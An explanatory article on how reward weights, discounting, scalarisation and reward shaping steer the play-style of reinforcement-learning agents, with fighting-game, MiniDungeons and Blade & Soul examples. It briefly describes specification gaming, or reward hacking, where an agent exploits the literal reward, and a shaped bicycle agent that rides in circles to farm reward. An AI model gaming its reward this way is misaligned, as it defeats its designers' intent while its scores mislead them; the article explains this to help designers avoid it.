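# Tuning Reward Weights to Steer the Behaviour Style of Reinforcement-Learning Agents

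## Rewards, weights and play-style: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying things out and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for what happens. Engineers use it to train video game characters, walking robots and, more recently, language models. A designer writes the rules for computing the reward, which is usually a sum of several scores, each multiplied by a number called a weight. Two agents that learn the same game under different weights can play it quite differently. One might attack constantly, while the other hangs back and waits for a mistake. Tuning reward weights for style means adjusting these numbers until the agent plays the way the designer wants.

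### Learning from reward

In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe the problem of an agent that learns behaviour through trial and error in a changing environment. The environment is everything the agent acts on. In a one-on-one fighting game, it includes the arena, the rules and the opponent. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which is a complete description of the situation. In the fighting game, the state covers where both fighters stand, how much health each has left and the time on the clock. The agent takes an action, such as a punch, a block or a step back. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero.

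A policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's vocabulary, distinguishes deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same situation, from stochastic policies, which give each action a probability. A fighter with a stochastic policy might block a given kick seven times in ten and counterattack the other three.

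One bout, from the opening bell to the knockout, is an episode. What training tries to maximise is the total reward over an episode rather than the reward at any single step. This total is the return, and later rewards usually count for less in it:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview with the same title as the older survey, the discount factor keeps the sum finite when the interaction could go on forever and gives more weight to rewards that arrive sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

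The discount factor γ affects style more than it may seem to. Suppose the fighting agent acts ten times a second and γ is 0.99. At the start of the fight, a win after 30 seconds is then worth about 5 per cent of its full value, and a win after a minute about 0.2 per cent. This pushes the agent hard towards quick finishes, even if the designer has not added a reward for speed. If γ is 0.999, the two figures are 74 and 55 per cent, and the push is much gentler.

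Training typically starts from a policy that acts roughly at random. The agent plays many episodes, and the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher returns more probable. The agent doesn't need to be shown correct moves, but it learns only from what it has tried. If it never lands a throw during training, it has no evidence that throws are worth anything. Every learning algorithm therefore has to split its effort between exploiting moves that already work and exploring ones that might work better.

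### A reward with several terms

A designer rarely cares about one thing only. The usual solution is to compute several reward terms separately and add them with weights:

R = w₁ r₁ + w₂ r₂ + … + wₙ rₙ

Take a fighting agent that should win, keep its health and finish quickly. The first term is 1 when the agent wins and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of health it has left at the end of the bout. The third is −1 for every second that passes. Let the weights be 10, 5 and 0.1, and leave discounting aside. A win after 30 seconds with 40 per cent of health left then earns 10 + 2 − 3 = 9. A win after 75 seconds with 90 per cent left earns 10 + 4.5 − 7.5 = 7. The quick and costly win comes out ahead, though halving the weight on time is enough to reverse the order. (The weights do not measure importance directly, since they depend on the units: if the designer counted time in frames instead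 of seconds, the same preference would need a much smaller number.)

It helps to separate task reward, which the agent receives for doing the job, from style reward, which it receives for how it does the job. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, an account of work on game characters, defines the total reward as A times the style reward plus B times the task reward, and leaves the designer to find the right ratio. In the fighting game, winning is the task, while health and speed are matters of style.

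Whether a reward term counts as task or style depends on the designer's purpose, however. In the Microsoft Research experiments, an agent had to walk around two walls to reach a goal. The time it took was part of the task reward, and the style was keeping a natural distance from the walls. A term for speed can therefore belong to either category. The learning algorithm receives only the sum of the terms, without these labels. If giving up some wins gains more health reward than the win reward it loses, training will push the agent to give up those wins, even though the designer labelled winning as the task and didn't mean it to be traded away.

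Rewards in robotics usually have more than three terms. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) cites a reward for a four-legged walking robot that combines forward speed, turning speed, body steadiness, foot clearance, collision avoidance, smooth movement and low motor effort. Each term needs a weight, and each weight changes the effect of the others.

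### Play-style and skill

Play-style is a stable pattern in how an agent plays, as distinct from how well it plays. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on video games, Lin (2025) argues that an agent shows a style when it acts in an environment that responds to it and leaves it more than one workable option. New background music or sharper graphics count as part of play-style only if they change the player's decisions. When only one option works, the agent cannot show a style. Lin's example is a player who has memorised the known winning strategy for the first player in the unrestricted form of Gomoku, a board game, and simply carries it out.

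The same condition limits what reward weights can do. If a fighting game has a single dominant tactic, a designer can still reward the agent for playing differently, but the agent will lose more bouts as a result. The designer can change the agent's style with few extra losses when the game has several tactics of roughly equal strength.

Skill is easier to define than style. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, which is about game agents at Electronic Arts, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) define skill as how efficiently an agent completes the task it is designed for. They define style as how the player engages with the game and what makes the play enjoyable, and admit that this definition is vague. In the fighting game, the win rate against a fixed set of opponents is a reasonable measure of skill but reveals little about style, because a patient fighter and a reckless one may both win 60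 per cent of their bouts. Lin gives the example of professional Go, where observers readily tell apart players with similar ratings.

An agent's style and skill are not independent, though. Zhao and colleagues describe a trade-off between them, and note that a highly skilled agent may play in a way no human could, for instance because it reacts too fast. A fighter that protects its health above all else will pass up attacks that would have won the bout. Anyone who claims to have changed an agent's style should therefore also report the effect on its skill.

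To check whether the intended style has appeared, the designer needs a style measure, which is a statistic of the agent's observed behaviour. Choosing one is hard because a statistic can change when the style does not. Suppose the designer wants an aggressive fighter. A short average bout could indicate aggression, but bouts are also short when the agent loses quickly. Attacks per second includes punches thrown at empty air. The share of time spent within striking distance is also high for an agent that the opponent has trapped in a corner.

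Researchers at Microsoft Research faced the same difficulty in the simple world of two walls and a goal. They wanted the agent to take the more central path that a human player might take, and measured this by its average distance to the nearest wall. They call this measure an approximation and concede that the movement they wanted was subtler than staying away from walls. They argue that designers can recognise a style far more easily than they can describe it mathematically. Zhao and colleagues rely on this recognition by having designers play with or against the agents and judge whether the experience is as intended. The designers' judgement is also a substitute for players' responses, which the studio really cares about but cannot measure until the game is on sale.

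Using the same statistic to reward a style and to check for it can mislead. If the designer rewards the agent for attacks per second and then measures attacks per second, a rise shows that training worked, but not that the agent now comes across as aggressive. Establishing that requires a different measure or a person watching the agent.

### From the designer's objective to the observed behaviour

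When an agent plays in the wrong style, the reward is sometimes, but not always, at fault. Four things affect whether an agent plays the way its designer wants, and they are easy to confuse.

| | What it is | In the fighting game |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective | What the designer wants, written down or not | A fighter that wins briskly without being reckless |
| Written reward | The terms and weights in the code | 10 for a win, 5 times the health left, −0.1 per second |
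| Policy | The rule that training arrives at | A network that gives each move a probability in each situation |
| Observed behaviour | What the agent does while someone watches or keeps a log | Fifty recorded bouts against three opponents |

**Objective and written reward.** The designer may leave out a term, choose poor weights, or pick a term that measures something close to the intended quality but not the quality itself. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) borrows the terms "ideal specification" for what the designer intended and "design specification" for what the designer implemented. The paper also counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as part of the specification. For example, a fighter whose training partners never block may learn to attack wildly even if the weights are sound. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*,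 observes that many researchers never have to deal with the gap between the intended and implemented specifications, because they test their methods on standard benchmarks that come with a reward already written. In a real application, the way the designer specifies the reward is a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

A reward determines which policies would be best, but training may not find one of them. The agent may never have tried the better tactic, or training may have stopped early. El Mabsout and colleagues warn that weighted sums often lead training to mediocre solutions when the objectives conflict. Lin notes that agents trained with the same reward and algorithm can also behave differently just because their networks started from different random numbers. So if a designer trains one agent at each of two weight settings and sees two styles, the weights may not be the reason.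 The designer needs several training runs at each setting to tell.

A designer can often tell whether the reward or the training is at fault by recording the desired play. A person plays in the intended style against the same opponents the agent faced, over enough bouts to even out luck, and the designer scores the recording with the written reward. If the person's return is higher than the agent's, training has missed a policy that earns more reward. If it is clearly lower, the reward favours the unwanted play, and the designer has to change the reward.

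**Policy and observed behaviour.** A policy determines how an agent acts in every situation that could arise, but an observer sees only the situations that did. Starting positions, luck and the behaviour of others all affect the record, as Lin points out, so one policy can produce different results. A fighter that mainly counterattacks looks timid against a passive opponent and aggressive against a reckless one. Conversely, policies with quite different tendencies produce the same move when only one move avoids defeat, so they will look alike in a log full of such situations.

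El Mabsout and colleagues use "intent-to-behavior gap" for the whole difference between what the designer intended and how the trained agent behaves. A designer who compares only the intention and the final behaviour cannot tell whether the fault lies in the weights, the training or the testing. Changing the weights directly addresses badly chosen weights. It may also happen to improve training, but it does not fix a test against unrepresentative opponents.

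A proxy reward is the reward used in training when it differs from the designer's objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out that such a reward can produce the right behaviour in the situations the designer considered and still go wrong in others, so a flawed proxy may pass every test its designer thought to run.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes specification gaming, often called reward hacking, as an agent exploiting the literal reward in a way that departs from the designer's intent. This is hard to notice because the agent scores well on the written reward while defeating its purpose, so the training figures look excellent. A fighter that has failed to learn scores badly by any standard, and its designer can see the problem in the training figures.

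## How a set of weights selects a behaviour

Reward weights select a behaviour by ranking policies. Each policy has an average total under each reward term, and the weights combine these totals into a single score. The policy with the highest score is optimal, and the goal of training is to find it. In practice training often ends with a worse policy, but the ranking alone explains why a large increase in a weight can leave the behaviour unchanged, and why some styles do not appear at any weight.

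### One total for each reward term

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a policy by a list of numbers, which they call its value vector. Each number is the expected discounted total of one reward term. For term i it is

Vᵢ = average of (rᵢ,₀ + γ rᵢ,₁ + γ² rᵢ,₂ + …)

where the average runs over many episodes played with that policy. A fighting agent with terms for winning, health and time therefore has three totals, and its expected return is

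w₁ V₁ + w₂ V₂ + … + wₙ Vₙ

This is the dot product of the weights and the totals. The equation holds because the order of addition doesn't matter. Applying the weights at every step and then summing over time gives the same result as summing each term over time and then applying the weights.

The score therefore depends on a policy only through its totals. Suppose one fighter keeps half its health by blocking and another keeps half by staying out of reach, and both win equally often and equally fast. They have the same score at every setting of the weights. A designer who cares about the difference needs to add a reward term that measures it.

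### Three ways to fight

In a hypothetical fighting game with only three policies, the designer scores each policy by its win rate plus w times the share of health it keeps, with no discounting. A bout that reaches the time limit does not count as a win, so a fighter can keep its health without winning.

| Policy | Win rate | Health kept | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 | Score at w = 0.7 | Score at w = 1 |
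|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Mixed | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.915 | 1.050 |
| Defensive | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.880 | 0.960 | 1.200 |

Rush scores 0.80 + 0.20w and Defensive scores 0.40 + 0.80w, so Rush has the highest score up to about w = 0.67 and Defensive does above that. The optimal fighter therefore plays identically at w = 0.1 and w = 0.6, but between w = 0.6 and w = 0.7 its win rate halves and the health it keeps quadruples.

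No value of w selects Mixed. It scores higher than Rush only when w is above 0.80, and higher than Defensive only when w is below 0.57, so it never beats both. This is awkward for the designer, who may well have wanted Mixed when adding a health term to a game about winning.

If Mixed kept 0.55 of its health instead of 0.45, it would have the highest score for every w between 0.57 and 0.80. It needs to keep more than 0.50 to have the highest score at any w, because its win rate is halfway between those of the other two styles and 0.50 is halfway between their health values. A designer who tried only w = 0.5 and w = 1 would still see only Rush and Defensive, and might conclude that the game has no middle style.

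Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give the same warning in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, using a power station as an example. An engineer who wants to double the average power output cannot simply double the reward for power, because the outcome need not change in proportion to the weight. In the fighting game, doubling w from 0.3 to 0.6 has no effect, while doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 replaces one style with its opposite.

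### Corners and edges

The optimal behaviour stays fixed and then jumps as w changes, for a geometric reason. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with win rate on the horizontal axis and health on the vertical axis. All points with the same score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on w. As this line moves outward without tilting, it last touches the set of achievable points at a corner, which is the best policy. Changing w tilts the line, but the best policy stays at the same corner until the line lies flat along an edge. Tilting the line further moves the best policy to the corner at the other end of that edge.

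The argument works only if the set of achievable totals has straight edges and definite corners. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that this set is a convex polytope when the environment has finitely many states and actions, the agent discounts later rewards, and an episode may begin in any state. A convex polytope has flat sides and contains the straight line between any two of its points. A deterministic policy achieves the totals at each corner.

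Reaching the points between the corners requires policies that choose at random. A fighter that flips a coin before each bout to choose between Rush and Defensive wins 0.60 of its bouts and keeps 0.50 of its health on average, which is halfway along the edge between the two. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, stress that the polytope result holds only for such stochastic policies. Deterministic policies give the designer only a set of separate points.

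The size of the jump the designer sees depends on the game. Li and colleagues also show that in almost all environments two neighbouring corners differ in the action taken in just one state. Real games have vast numbers of states, so many corners may lie close together, and the totals may then change in small steps. But a single different action early on, such as backing off instead of charging in the opening second, may make everything after it look different. Where actions are continuous, as with the torque in a robot's joints, the boundary can be curved and the optimum can shift gradually with the weight.

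Searching over weights is therefore an inefficient way to list the available styles. There are infinitely many settings to try, many of them select the same corner, and the search can miss a corner that only a narrow range of weights selects. Li and colleagues' algorithm solves the weighted problem once to find a first corner, then moves between neighbouring corners along the outer boundary. This recovers the exact boundary, but the environment must be fully known and small enough to compute with, which rules out most video games.

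### What raising a weight guarantees

If the designer raises one weight and leaves the others alone, that term's total at the optimum never falls. Let A be an optimal policy at weight w and B an optimal policy at a larger weight w′. Write h for the total of the term in question, and s for the weighted sum of all the other terms. A is at least as good as B at w, and B is at least as good as A at w′:

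s_A + w h_A ≥ s_B + w h_B

s_B + w′ h_B ≥ s_A + w′ h_A

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (w′ − w)(h_B − h_A) ≥ 0. Since w′ > w, h_B is at least h_A. The argument holds for both deterministic and stochastic policies, provided the agent can choose from the same policies at both weights.

The same fact appears in the shape of the best achievable score. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this score, plotted against the weights, is made of straight pieces and is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. In the fighting game, the slope is the share of health that the selected behaviour keeps, which is 0.20 for Rush up to w = 0.67 and 0.80 for Defensive afterwards.

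The guarantee is limited, because raising a weight may not change the total. For example, a designer who raises w from 0.1 to 0.6 gets the same Rush fighter, and one who raises it from 0.7 to 7 gets the same Defensive fighter. The guarantee also covers only one weight at a time. If the designer raises the weights on health and speed together, health may fall.

When a term's weight is raised, the weighted sum of the other terms can only stay level or fall, as long as w is not negative. This follows from the first inequality in the proof. With two terms, health improves at the expense of winning whenever the optimal totals change. With three or more, one of the others may rise while another drops further.

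A designer can protect the task reward by keeping the style weight small. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for language-model agents that search for information before answering a question. The agent receives a score between 0 and 1 for its answer, plus 0.25 times a score, also between 0 and 1, for how much relevant material it retrieved. A fully correct answer therefore always earns more than a completely wrong one. However, a partly correct answer can still earn more than a better one if its retrieval score is higher. For example, an answer scoring 0.4 with perfect retrieval earns 0.65, while an answer scoring 0.6 with no relevant material retrieved earns only 0.6.

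A bound on single-episode rewards is also a poor guide to which policy is optimal. In the fighting game, any w below 1 ensures that every win earns more than every bout that isn't won, however much health the fighter keeps. Yet at w = 0.7 the optimal policy is Defensive, which wins half as often as Rush but keeps enough health to earn a higher average reward. A designer who wants to preserve the win rate has to compare the policies' average rewards, not the best and worst outcomes of one bout.

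Finally, the guarantee applies to the total of the reward term, which may differ from the designer's measure of style. If the designer wants a cautious fighter and measures caution by blocks per minute, a larger weight on health may produce a fighter that runs away and never blocks. Discounting can make the two differ even when both count the same event. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each hit, acts ten times a second and has γ = 0.99. One hit after 5 seconds is worth 0.61, while three hits after 20 seconds are worth 0.40 together. Raising the weight on hits could therefore favour a policy that lands fewer hits but lands them sooner.

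### Styles that no weights select

Mixed is an acceptable policy by the usual standard. Researchers call a policy Pareto optimal when no other policy does better on one term without doing worse on another, and they call the set of these policies the Pareto front. Mixed is Pareto optimal among the three deterministic fighters because Rush wins more but keeps less health, and Defensive does the reverse.

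The weighted sum misses Mixed because Mixed lies in a concave part of the front, inside the straight line from Rush to Defensive. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) drew attention to this problem early in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, still count it as a fundamental disadvantage of linear weights that they cannot find deterministic policies in the concave parts of the front. Scalarisation means turning several totals into one score. The weighted sum is its linear form and remains by far the most popular form in this field, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

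If the agent may choose at random, Mixed is no longer Pareto optimal, because the coin-flipping fighter wins just as often and keeps 0.50 of its health against Mixed's 0.45. Qiu and colleagues show more generally that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of positive weights when stochastic policies are allowed. If only deterministic policies are allowed, some Pareto-optimal policies may not be optimal for any such weights.

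Which result applies depends on whether the designer would accept an agent that randomises. The coin-flipper matches or beats Mixed on both totals, but a player who meets it faces either a reckless or a timid opponent in each bout, never the balanced one the designer wanted. Randomising move by move can produce the same averages but may look erratic. Roijers and colleagues give a more serious example from medicine, where flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be unethical. They also describe a mine owner whose clients have different needs, and who therefore prefers a site with two minerals to richer sites with only one. If the two-mineral site yields too little, no pair of prices makes it the best choice, so a weighted sum can't represent the owner's preference.

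Even when random policies are acceptable, the weights give the designer little control over them. At exactly w = 0.67, Rush, Defensive and every random mixture of the two have the same score, so the designer cannot use w to make the agent choose Rush in 30 per cent of bouts. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions, one with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 on two objectives and the other with 0.8 and 0.2. Every mixture of the two scores the same under equal weights, and under any other weights the best policy always takes whichever action scores higher.

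They prefer a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarisation. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable total on each term, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and ranks policies by the largest result, with smaller being better. In the fighting game the best win rate and the best share of health are both 0.80. With equal weights of 1, the largest shortfall is 0.60 for Rush, 0.40 for Defensive and 0.35 for Mixed, so this formula selects Mixed. (If the agent may randomise, playing Rush in 40 per cent of bouts and Defensive in the rest brings the largest shortfall down to 0.24, and Mixed loses again.)

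If the designer scores an episode by how far its totals fall short of an ideal, the score is not the sum of the scores at each step. Suppose the ideal total is 3 on each of two terms, and an episode has two steps, with rewards of 0 and 3 in the first and 3 and 0 in the second. The totals match the ideal, so the shortfall is zero. But if the designer computes the shortfall at each step and adds the results, the episode scores poorly. Standard learning algorithms rely on rewards that add up over time, so the designer cannot simply replace the weighted sum with the shortfall. Another way to look for a middle style is to set a minimum for one term and maximise another.

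Hayes and colleagues criticise weighted sums more broadly, because a designer who adjusts weights until the behaviour looks acceptable sees only the policies tried along the way and may miss a much better one. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical coupling that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results, while the second tried several ways of combining the two goals and found some better policies. This doesn't show that linear weights caused the difference, since a wider search with linear weights might also have helped. Shah and Jeewa (2025) report in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* that, in a comparison in discrete environments, scalarisation often had difficulty approximating the front accurately.

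### Smoothing the switch with an entropy bonus

Many learning algorithms add a small reward for unpredictability, which keeps the agent trying different actions. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly over the available actions. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and greatest when all actions are equally likely. The algorithm adds α times the entropy to the return, where α is a positive number that the designer sets.

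This bonus makes the optimal policy stochastic, so the switch between styles becomes gradual instead of sudden. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the fighter picks one of the three styles before each bout and the bonus applies only to that choice. The optimal probability of each style is then proportional to exp(score / α). With α = 0.1, the fighter plays Rush 54 per cent of the time at w = 0.5, 37 per cent at w = 0.67 and 24 per cent at w = 0.8. At the same weights, it plays Defensive 20, 37 and 53 per cent of the time. Mixed stays at about a quarter and is never the most likely choice, because it never has the highest score. The change is much sharper with α = 0.01, where Rush falls from 98 per cent at w = 0.6 to 12 per cent at w = 0.7.

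Algorithms usually apply the entropy bonus at every action, so the randomness affects single moves. A weight near a switching point may produce a fighter that hesitates between attacking and retreating, even though its average health and win rate look moderate. The monotonicity result still holds because the bonus behaves like one more reward term with a fixed weight.

### Different rewards with the same optimal policy

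The same behaviour can be optimal over a range of weights, so an observer cannot recover the exact weights from an optimal agent's behaviour. For example, a Rush fighter is consistent with every w from 0 to 0.67. Some changes to a reward do not change the optimal behaviour in any environment.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's score by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Only the ratios between weights matter, which leaves a reward with two terms only one independent setting. Roijers and colleagues make the weights add up to 1, and on that scale the switch from Rush to Defensive comes at 0.6 for winning and 0.4 for health. With an entropy bonus, rescaling the weights can change behaviour unless the designer multiplies α by the same number. In the example with α = 0.1 and w = 0.5, multiplying only the other weights by ten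 raises the share of Rush from 54 to over 99 per cent.

A term's weight depends on its units, so rescaling only one term changes its influence on the sum unless its weight is adjusted to match. Li and colleagues note that a term on a much larger scale than the rest can dominate the sum even with a small weight, and the designer may need several corrections to restore the balance.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how long the episode lasts. If it can, a positive constant encourages longer episodes and a negative one encourages shorter episodes.

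*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced a less obvious change. Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn, for instance a reward for getting closer to a goal that it would otherwise rarely reach. This practice, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it ended up riding in circles to collect that reward repeatedly. An agent gains reward by circling whenever the reward for approaching the goal exceeds the penalty for moving away.

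Ng and colleagues' remedy is to derive the extra reward from a potential, a number Φ that the designer assigns to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the shaping rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. (If the episode ends, the designer must set the final state's potential to zero.) The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the optimal value of a state under the shaped reward is its original optimal value minus Φ.

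Suppose a designer wants an aggressive fighter and adds a potential-based term with Φ set to 1 within striking distance and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 for stepping into range, −0.01 for each step it stays there and −1 for stepping out. After discounting, the penalties for staying and leaving exactly cancel the reward for approaching, so the optimal fighter is no more aggressive than before, however large the term's weight. A reward of 0.01 for each step within range does not cancel out and can change the optimal behaviour. A style term should therefore reward being in the desired condition, whereas a potential-based term rewards moving towards it and penalises moving away.

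The potential can still make learning faster or slower. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that adding it is equivalent to giving certain learners different initial estimates of how good each action is. The Brown slides give the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where a potential based on the pole's angle lets the agent learn early on that tipping over is bad. A poor potential makes the agent waste exploration but doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

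Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: for any added reward without the potential-based form, there is some environment in which it changes which policy is best. In a particular game, it may still leave the best policy unchanged, as the health term does for any w below 0.67. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to characterise all the changes that preserve optimal policies. In robotics, however, most successes have used simpler shaping rewards that can alter the final behaviour, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*.

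### Behaviours that no Markov reward expresses

So far the reward terms have been fixed and only the weights have varied. A designer can also write new terms, which raises the question of whether some reward exists for every behaviour. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the view of four prominent researchers that maximising a single number over time is sufficient. The researchers had written that such a number can represent goals including weighted combinations of objectives. That is true of linear combinations, but it doesn't settle whether every goal takes that form.

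The usual kind of reward is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who names a set of acceptable deterministic policies and needs a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other deterministic policy worse. They prove that for some environments and some acceptable sets, no Markov reward does this.

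One of the paper's examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A fighter that circles its opponent shows why a reward can fail to select only this kind of behaviour. Suppose the designer accepts a fighter that always circles left or one that always circles right, but not one that keeps changing direction, and the state records only where the fighters stand. Both acceptable fighters pass through every position on the circle. If both are optimal, then moving left and moving right are both optimal at every position. A fighter that changes direction at every step therefore makes only optimal moves, so it is optimal too.

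To solve this, the designer has to add memory to the state, because no choice of weights will work, and neither will a new term that depends only on position. If the state also records the last direction, a penalty for changing direction makes the two steady fighters best. Alternatively, the designer can settle for one direction and reward it.

These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested whether any Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every configuration, some sets could not be expressed, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The proportion fell when the researchers let acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each beat every unacceptable one. Random sets in tiny environments are weak evidence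 of how often a designer of a commercial game would meet the problem, but the results suggest that a style that permits several very different behaviours is harder to reward than one that permits a few similar ones.

When a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues' algorithm finds it efficiently. They tried it on a grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35 per cent of the time. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moves at right angles to its intended path and relies on slipping to make progress. An agent trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, training settled on similar but not identical behaviour. The method needs a complete model of the environment and an explicit list of acceptable policies, which few designers could supply for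 a real game. Even if a style can be expressed by a separate reward in each of several arenas, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies three other classes of task and derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express them. One class is risk-sensitive tasks, in which the spread of outcomes matters as well as the average. For example, one fighter might always finish with half its health, while another finishes with full health half the time and none the other half. Both keep 0.50 on average, so no weight on health can favour one over the other, although a player would see their styles as different. If the designer instead rewards the square root of the remaining health, the steady fighter averages 0.71 per bout and the erratic one 0.50.

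## Training one agent for each set of weights

The most direct way to get several styles is to train a separate agent for each. The designer chooses weights for one style, trains an agent with them, measures how it plays, and then repeats the process with new weights for the next style.

### Procedural personas

In *Generative Agents for Player Decision Modeling in Games*, Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues trained five agents to play MiniDungeons, a small game in which a hero crosses a dungeon of monsters, treasures and potions to reach an exit. Each agent represents a type of player. The researchers later called such agents procedural personas and proposed that level designers use them as stand-ins for human testers.

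Every agent received 0.5 for reaching the exit, and four of them had one extra reward term. The kills and treasures below are averages for a single pass through all ten levels, which hold 80 monsters and 70 treasures.

| Persona | Extra reward | Monsters killed | Treasures collected | Deaths in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 22.7 | 9.4 | 13 |
| Runner | −0.01 per move | 22.6 | 7.8 | 22 |
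| Survivalist | −1 for dying | 21.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Monster Killer | 1 per monster | 53.8 | 9.4 | 63 |
| Treasure Collector | 1 per treasure | 48.2 | 48.9 | 169 |

Two of the extra rewards changed the agent's play a great deal, and the other two changed it little. In several levels the Baseline, Runner and Survivalist agents all took the shortest path to the exit, which usually had too few monsters to kill the hero. Discounting probably contributed to this similarity. With γ at 0.9, each extra move cut the value of the exit by 10 per cent, so the Baseline agent had an incentive to finish in fewer moves even without a penalty on them.

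The Treasure Collector killed almost as many monsters as the Monster Killer, because monsters guarded many of the treasures. A designer who looked only at kills would have called both agents aggressive. The Treasure Collector also died in most of its runs, since its reward had no penalty for dying. It lost the exit reward when it died, but an exit 20 moves away adds only about 0.06 to the return, while a nearby treasure adds nearly 1.

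The same weights did not always produce the same style. *Evolving Personas for Player Decision Modeling*, a follow-up by Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues, lists the same rewards for the Survivalist but reports that it killed an average of 4.0 monsters instead of 21.4. It sometimes stopped when monsters blocked its path. The researchers also used similar rewards to produce a second set of personas with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations. In situations from recorded human games, these personas chose the same move as their reinforcement-learning counterparts only 63 to 72 per cent of the time. Weights that suit one learning method may therefore need adjusting for another.

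In *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018) moved to a more complex version of the game and to planning agents, which search through possible moves before acting. The Monster Killer's score became 0.7 times the share of monsters killed plus 0.3 times its closeness to the exit, minus 5 if the hero died. The first two parts add up to at most 1, so no number of kills could make up for a death. Designers still write persona rewards by hand. *RIDGE* (2026) has separate rewards for an Explorer, a Survivor, a Craftsman and a Warrior, and blends them according to the situation in the game.

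### Three fighters in Blade & Soul

*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) trained aggressive, balanced and defensive agents for one-on-one duels in Blade & Soul, a commercial online game. A duel ends when one fighter runs out of health or after three minutes. All three agents received a reward of 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. They also gained reward for damage dealt and lost reward for damage taken, with full health counting as 10. Three further settings were meant to produce the different styles.

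| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time penalty per step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own health : opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Mean match length | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |

The agents act ten times a second, and the aggressive one receives a time penalty of 0.08 per second. Ignoring discounting, the penalty over a full three minutes would total 14.4, more than the reward for winning. The distance penalty grows with the gap between the fighters, which pushes the agent to close in. The health ratio affects which exchanges of blows are worthwhile. At 5:5, a fighter that deals as much damage as it takes breaks even. At 6:4, it has to deal more than one and a half times the damage it takes to make a net gain. The defensive agent therefore has a reason to refuse an even exchange, and it receives no time penalty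 for waiting.

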